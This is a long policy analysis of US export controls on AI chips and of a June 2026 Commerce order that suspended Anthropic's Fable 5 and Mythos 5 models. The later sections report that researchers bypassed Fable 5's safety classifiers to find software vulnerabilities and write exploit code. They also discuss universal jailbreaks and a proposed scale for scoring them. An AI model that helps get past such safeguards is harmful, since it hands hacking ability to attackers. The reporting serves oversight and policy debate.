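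Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to the Allied Powers' rationing in the First World War. Companies in middle-tier countries could obtain chips outside the national cap in two ways. Any customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. A data-centre company could also apply for approved status, which would let it buy more than six times as much as its country could otherwise receive. American and allied companies with a worldwide approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

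Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would burden American companies and offend the countries in the middle tier. The older controls on China stayed in force. BIS issued warnings in place of the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" the EAR. It also said suppliers should be suspicious if a data centre trains models for Chinese companies, since the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers are expected to ask questions in such cases, but the warning does not by itself forbid the sale.

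The retreat also left companies unsure whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied. BIS did not confirm until May 31, 2026, that it did, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published limits. Nvidia told investors that the government feared the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Three months later the administration allowed sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

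The reversal came while the administration was negotiating with Beijing over trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue, since earlier administrations had refused to bargain over export controls at all. Moolenaar proposed tying the limit to China's progress instead of restoring the ban. American companies could then always sell chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, which would take customers from Huawei without giving Chinese developers much that they lacked.

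President Trump gave a similar reason when he announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. According to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), he said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. But the H200 is a much bigger concession than the H20, because its TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, is 6.7 times that of the H20.

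BIS put the decision into effect with its January 2026 move to case-by-case review, which also covered AMD's MI325X. Besides the laboratory test in the United States, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) attaches these terms:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- Production for China may not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.
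- The buyer must screen its own users, so that prohibited parties cannot reach the chips remotely.

The government also takes 25 percent of the sale. At the same time, it raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The government can collect its share through a tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing.

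BIS approved far more chips for sale to Chinese buyers than companies delivered. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military.

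Few of these chips reached China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, but none had arrived by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the committee's data still listed several large approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the H200 to China. The figure of 879,000 is therefore good evidence of what the government was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power Chinese companies gained.

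### Diverted chips

Smugglers can evade a licence requirement by using a buyer in a country where the seller needs no licence. The buyer tells the seller it will use the chips itself, then resells them to someone in China. The seller's records look correct, and BIS has few ways to check on a server after it leaves the factory.

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers and officials rely on indirect evidence, the strongest of which comes from criminal cases. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* identifies them as associates of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to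 *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together, those deals total at least $800 million. Both figures are minimums, because they include only what investigators and reporters found.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but its median is about a sixth of the number of chips that BIS approved for legal sale to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. If sellers had shipped everything BIS approved, legal sales could easily have exceeded smuggling.

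Trade statistics are weaker evidence of chip smuggling than they seem. Nvidia recorded 22 percent of its global revenue from chip sales in Singapore, but only 1 percent of its chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that most chips sold through Singapore never enter the country because sellers ship them directly to other destinations. A company's billing address does not show where its chips went, so these figures cannot show how much smuggling occurs.

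### Computing rented in third countries

The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not state whether that phrase covered chips that a data centre bought to rent to a Chinese company. Many in the industry assumed that it did not. As direct sales to China collapsed, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, the National Law Review reports. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule removed the caps that would have limited these imports.

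Renting also makes inspections less useful. An inspector who finds every chip at its recorded location can rule out smuggling but cannot tell who is using the chips over the network.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, drew attention to both problems. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Authorities investigated for more than two years whether it had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days over a relationship with Megaspeed's former head. BIS released its rule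 on rented computing four days after he resigned, and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the following week. But the practice the rule addresses was several years old and involved many other companies.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19, BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies immediately while BIS collects comments and may still revise it. Its centre is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

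1. Is the item an advanced AI chip, a server that contains such chips, or related software or technology?
2. Is it going to a data centre outside the United States?
3. Does that data centre give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or will it?
4. Does the exporter know this?

A company counts as coming from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case.

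**The limit.** To find the aggregate TPP, an exporter adds up the TPP of all the chips to which the restricted companies have access. For H100s the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed it, as would five of the company's large GB200 racks. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

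By a rough calculation, 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a common assumption for training, would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Epoch AI estimated that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take those chips more than seven months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing below the limit to run models for customers or train small ones, but training a leading model this way would be very slow, even before counting the experiments that come first.

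**Linked data centres.** BIS adds together data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a network connects them, to stop a company from staying below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of five sites. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers work done through intermediaries. For example, if a firm in Dubai rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's access counts.

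The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects a chip supplier to obtain information on how a data centre customer screens its own clients, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those clients. The supplier has no incentive to avoid asking, because if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

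Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Under the rule, the change of use counts as a new transfer of the chips within Thailand, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. A supplier that sells chips without a licence must warn its customers about this requirement.

Data centres that already provided access above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule may still be delivered if they arrive within 30 days.

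The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that recommends products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten found that this contradicts the rule's introduction, which suggests that these systems can run for only 90 days without a licence.

BIS also said that, in its view, the older 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This interpretation can cover small sites that fall below the new limit of 12 million TPP, such as a data centre that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company. Renting 1,000 of 10,000 H100s to the same company would exceed the new limit but not the 50 percent threshold. BIS has invited companies that broke the older requirement to report themselves. Many of them had believed their contracts were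 legal, and the National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive.

The rule also contains two controls that do not depend on rentals. The first is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. BIS may add more countries to the list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

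Second, the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS presumes that chips made with the most advanced processes are AI chips for data centres. The rule removes some of the ways a factory could rebut that presumption for a Chinese designer, so more of these orders will need a licence.

Finally, the rule deletes the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its country tiers and data-centre approvals. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

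### A control on the chip, not on the rental

Section 744.24 requires a licence to export or transfer a chip for certain uses (an end-use control), but not to sell computing time. A Chinese company can still rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in Texas, because those chips never left the United States. A Malaysian operator could also rent out chips that contain no American technology, because BIS would have no controlled item to regulate.

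WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule more broadly. The law firm argues that BIS appears to be regulating the service as well as the chips, and doubts that ECRA allows this. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access but that Congress has not enacted. That support suggests the bureau thought it needed a new law.

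The rule's legal basis is most doubtful for data centres that bought their chips lawfully before the rule and have not changed their customers since. They are not exporting anything and do not appear to be transferring anything either. BIS tells them to obtain a licence within 90 days, but WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that the licence would exempt them from. The legal basis is stronger for new shipments, because BIS has long controlled exports according to how the buyer will use them. Whether remote use of a model or computer can itself be an export is a separate legal question, which the June 2026 order to Anthropic made urgent.

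### Objections from industry and governments in Southeast Asia

The most specific complaint about the rule is that it treats companies unequally. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, said that two companies in the same building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are. Serene Nah, who runs the Asian business of the American operator Digital Realty, agreed that her company might have an advantage. But the exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so section 744.24 still applies to an American company's data centre in Singapore if it serves Chinese customers above the limit.

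BIS could defend the exemption by arguing that it can more easily inspect and punish American companies. That may be true, but the exemption still favours American cloud companies over their local competitors, and the United States has a commercial interest in that outcome.

Delay worries operators as well. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected new projects with Chinese links to wait for months. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He thought operators with Chinese customers would suffer most, followed by traders who resell servers and institutions that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies and research institutes. He expected firms that rent from an American cloud provider to be less affected.

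Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule because it has built the most data centres. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and that developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved, so even a modest slowdown in this investment would be noticeable.

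Neither government openly opposed the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply", and played down the damage because Western companies run most of the country's large data centres, mainly for their own use. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and asking Washington for "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks. He was more worried about supplies for users in Singapore than about lost trade in chips that pass through it. The telecoms company Singtel expected little effect on its AI service, whose customers are mainly public agencies, and had already installed two thirds of the service's planned capacity.

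The two governments' restraint is weak evidence that the rule is harmless, because both need licences from the department that wrote it and both were under pressure over Megaspeed. Analysts told The Straits Times more bluntly that Washington had clearly rushed the rule, pointing to drafting errors and to the gap for data centres in the United States.

### Bills in Congress

The January 2026 rule on the H200 and the November rule on rentals are both regulations, so a later administration could withdraw either one, as the Trump administration did with the Diffusion Rule. Several members of Congress want to write limits into law. By early December 2026 three bills were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act:

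- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip sales and block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one above the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access through overseas data centres.
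- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with them and then apply US controls to foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales, although the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee and sponsored the bill, compared it to the system for selling weapons abroad. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could then block a sale by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip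 Exports to China* (2026). Because a president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would usually need two thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that the president wanted. Public notice of each sale might have more effect than the power to block it, since most of what outsiders know about the 879,000 approved chips comes from data the committee chose to publish.

Nvidia and other members of an industry group objected that location tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia then announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can locate processors for government audits. The announcement came in the same week that senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The announcement weakens the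 objection that tracking might not be feasible, but it does not show whether determined smugglers could defeat the software. Location checks would also do little about rentals, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be.

The Megaspeed affair gave the bills new momentum. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, promised to work for their inclusion in the defence package. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach all three to the final package, with few changes. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package would probably become law. But at a similar stage in 2025, Nvidia, with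 White House support, persuaded negotiators to remove an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on scarce chips.

Two other bills had each passed only one chamber of Congress. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed, would let BIS directly license remote access to controlled equipment and so remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule.

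## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Remote Access Security Act would matter for AI models as well as chips, because few people who use an American model receive a copy of it. If answering their questions over the internet counts as an export, BIS can already decide which foreigners may use any American model. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the first known order based on the assumption that such answers are exports.

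### What it means to export a model

A developer most clearly exports a model when it sends the weights abroad, for example by copying them to a server in Frankfurt. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, access to weights is "probably" a release of technology, the event that export law regulates.

Under the deemed-export rule, a developer may also be exporting a model's weights if it lets a Canadian researcher on a visa in San Francisco open the file. A Canadian colleague in sales who only chats with the finished model receives much less than the researcher does.

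Like the sales colleague, customers never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS's earlier advisory opinions on cloud software depended on what the customer receives. According to BIS guidance quoted by WilmerHale, a company that provides computing capacity falls outside the EAR because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. In it, BIS explained that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that potential access alone is not a release.

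### The January 2025 control on weights

For AI models, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled only the weights. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform that many operations in three months.

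The rule exempted three kinds of weights:

- Weights that the developer had already published.
- Closed models that a developer built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- Closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

The last exemption made the limit movable. If C is the computing used to train a closed model and C_open is the computing used for the largest published one, the control applied only when

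C ≥ max(10²⁶, C_open).

If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would no longer be controlled. American companies would therefore not need a licence to export a model less powerful than one anyone could download. But the rule also treated computing as a measure of danger, and it is only a rough one. BIS did not believe that any model met the threshold in January 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-5 is also below the threshold.

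Exporters needed a licence to send a model above the limit to any destination, and BIS would refuse by default outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also applied to foreign developers. If a French company trained a large enough model on American chips, the model's weights became subject to the EAR, and the company could have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a customer in Brazil.

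Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes another use of the entry. The rule presumed that certain cloud services would result in an unauthorised export of model weights. A cloud provider that let a Chinese customer train a large model on its chips therefore risked violating the rule, even though the rule did not control the rental itself.

The weights control never took practical effect, because the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also covered it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. Commerce announced a "rescission" in a press release but left the text in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The auditors concluded in May 2026 that it was, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.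 In July 2026, The National Law Review found entry 4E091 still in the regulations, where officials could have revived it without notice.

The November 2026 chip rule appears to have ended that possibility. It rescinded the regulations implementing the Diffusion Rule, according to The Vanguard USA, and the control on model weights was one of them. A narrower restriction on weights comes from the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

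### From the release of Fable 5 to its return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

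The government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

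The EAR defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone that day, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The next day, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16.

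Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, two weeks after the first. It dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for trusted organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's customers went without the model for 19. Bove (2026) rounded this to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while The Next Web gave roughly three weeks in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

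Not all earlier users regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government has said little in public. In his first letter, Lutnick cited powers to control civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use, but he did not explain what danger he saw. In his second, he said that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach someone who should not have them, and had found the safeguards appropriate for trusted partners.

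Much of the argument for caution comes from Anthropic's description of the models. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a method that defeated them entirely would have given those abilities to any customer, including a foreign intelligence officer. Officials heard of a bypass within three days of the release. They could not yet be sure how much further it went, and an attacker could have done a great deal of damage while they found out.

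Anthropic says the government misjudged the report. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them, which the June 12 statement did not mention. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

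If those tests are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone, because a Chinese company already offered it. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake, but the government has published no evidence to contradict them. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's account of a government unit's view, but Commerce did lift the order, which suggests that the department was satisfied by the end of June.

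Anthropic still changed its product by training a new classifier with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The deeper disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic had said at the launch that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It planned to make such a jailbreak hard to find and to catch anyone who used it. It warned that if the government recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no company could release a new one. This warning seems right, but any release involves a judgement about how many failures to tolerate, and Anthropic profits if more are tolerated.

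Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, but that this order did not follow one.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

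Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The order's reach is harder to justify, because Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries and the order covered all foreigners. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agent can open an account in Canada as easily as in Shanghai, so the risk of diversion exists everywhere. This is a serious point about internet services, but it would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product with a military use. BIS had never used the section that way.

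Section 4817 names no countries, so it suits a worldwide control better, but it may require more procedure. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House read the statute as requiring Commerce to complete an interagency and public notice process before it controls an emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether Commerce had done so. Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). No court has decided whether he is right, though an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for a full review.

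Both grounds also assume there is an item that export law covers. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before language models were a concern for export control.

Even if Fable 5 is controlled technology, Commerce still had to show that giving customers access to the model counts as releasing the technology to them. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that claim "a considerable stretch" because users receive only answers. If the essay is right, Commerce had no power over foreigners who used the models inside the United States. Commerce had a much stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, but they were among the first people it exempted.

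The exception for published software would also have been a problem for Commerce. Giving people access to Fable 5 was an export only if it amounted to giving them the model. But in that case Anthropic had arguably given the model to the public on June 9, and the EAR do not cover software that a company has widely distributed. Commerce might argue that a paid service with terms of use is not publication. The exception would not have helped Anthropic with Mythos 5, because the public never had access to it.

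Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different route, in which each answer might itself be technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. A detailed answer about a controlled weapon could qualify. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, whatever anyone asked them.

Mayer Brown infers from the pending Remote Access Security Act that Congress does not think BIS already has authority over remote access. An unpassed bill is modest evidence of what an older statute means, because its sponsors may only want to settle a doubt. The bureau's own support for the bill is stronger evidence that it lacks this authority.

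Passing the bill would leave some questions about the June order unresolved. BIS could regulate access only to items subject to the EAR, so it would still have to show that the EAR covers a model. Congressional supporters have also described the bill as a means to restrict foreign adversaries, which is a very different aim from stopping a Canadian programmer from using Claude.

**The lawsuit.** Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, brought a case that might have answered these questions. It has developers in Canada who relied on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and asking the court to set the order aside. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic did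 not join the suit, and told reporters that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Commerce has not conceded the point and could send another company the same kind of letter.

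### Distillation and limits by country

The Harvard essay expected Commerce to defend its view of access by pointing to distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model, called the student, to produce the same answers as a stronger one. For a question x and an answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each word, given the question and the words before it. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting what the stronger model would write. The student does not obtain the other model's weights and may be much smaller. It learns mostly from the kinds of questions its developer asked, so a developer who asks only about programming gets a better programmer and little else.

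Laboratories short of chips can use distillation to reduce the computing they need, and Anthropic cites this as a reason to keep Chinese laboratories away from American models. Anthropic's warnings about distillation would have given Commerce its best argument that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it.

The argument has a legal weakness. The EAR exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if the chance of this slow and difficult reconstruction does not make object code a release, distillation should not make a conversation with a chatbot a release. Distillation also recovers less than reconstruction does, because the student model only imitates the original.

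Limiting access by country is easier to justify as policy. It forces a foreign laboratory to work through intermediaries, which costs money and creates records that the developer can investigate. But a laboratory in Beijing can use accounts registered in Singapore, or buy answers from a company that has lawful access. A distiller differs from an ordinary customer mainly in the number and pattern of its questions. Providers can look for those differences in every account, wherever the customer lives, although a patient distiller will spread its questions over many accounts.

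A ban on all foreigners is a poor way to prevent distillation. It cuts off millions of people who ask ordinary questions, and someone willing to lie about who is behind an account can also lie about nationality. Nothing in the published parts of Lutnick's letters suggests that distillation prompted the order.

### A letter as a way to control a model

The letter took effect within hours, and if the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, even a week's delay might have been harmful. Commerce also had few other tools. The executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules the department may have to issue private, one-off directives.

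Such letters normally stop a named supplier from selling certain goods to particular buyers, often in China. This one applied to everyone abroad and, in practice, to everyone in the United States as well. It was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but it also cut off Mythos 5 for two weeks from the Glasswing partners, who defend networks against those spies. The partners included American organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure.

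Businesses that did not consider themselves exporters had to check whether they were. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for software that called the models automatically. For example, a firm in Ohio might have connected its sales system to Claude through an API and set it to switch to the newest version automatically. If an employee on a visa used that system, the firm could have been making deemed exports without knowing that Fable 5 was involved.

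Because the letter was secret, companies could not tell what would bring on the next one. The House members asked what criteria Commerce had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider:

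- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how much work it takes to use, and
- how easily others could find it.

The Amazon method would score low on the first count if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would at least let officials and developers argue about the same thing, although companies that write it have an interest in low scores.

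Negotiation ended the June order before a court could rule, so the case does not fit well with the pattern The National Law Review describes, in which Washington imposes controls overnight and companies need a lawsuit to undo them. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for joint research and advance copies of its reports on how criminals and spies misuse Claude. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and much of it may improve safety. But Anthropic made these promises while its newest product was off the market, and no published rule specified how much would be enough.

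Allies had a similar reason to worry. President Macron warned at the G7 that Washington could switch off AI overnight, which it had done days earlier. The order treated a French hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. Commerce could have exempted close allies from the start, as the Diffusion Rule had largely done, and kept the controls on the countries that section 744.22 names. Anthropic would then have had a simpler task than separating Americans from everyone else, though the exemption alone would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the company could not verify nationality quickly.

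The charge of unequal treatment is the hardest to judge. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked why the government could not do the same to OpenAI. To some extent, the government already had. According to Axios, OpenAI's model went through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer, apparently OpenAI, released its new models at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. However, OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had released its models.

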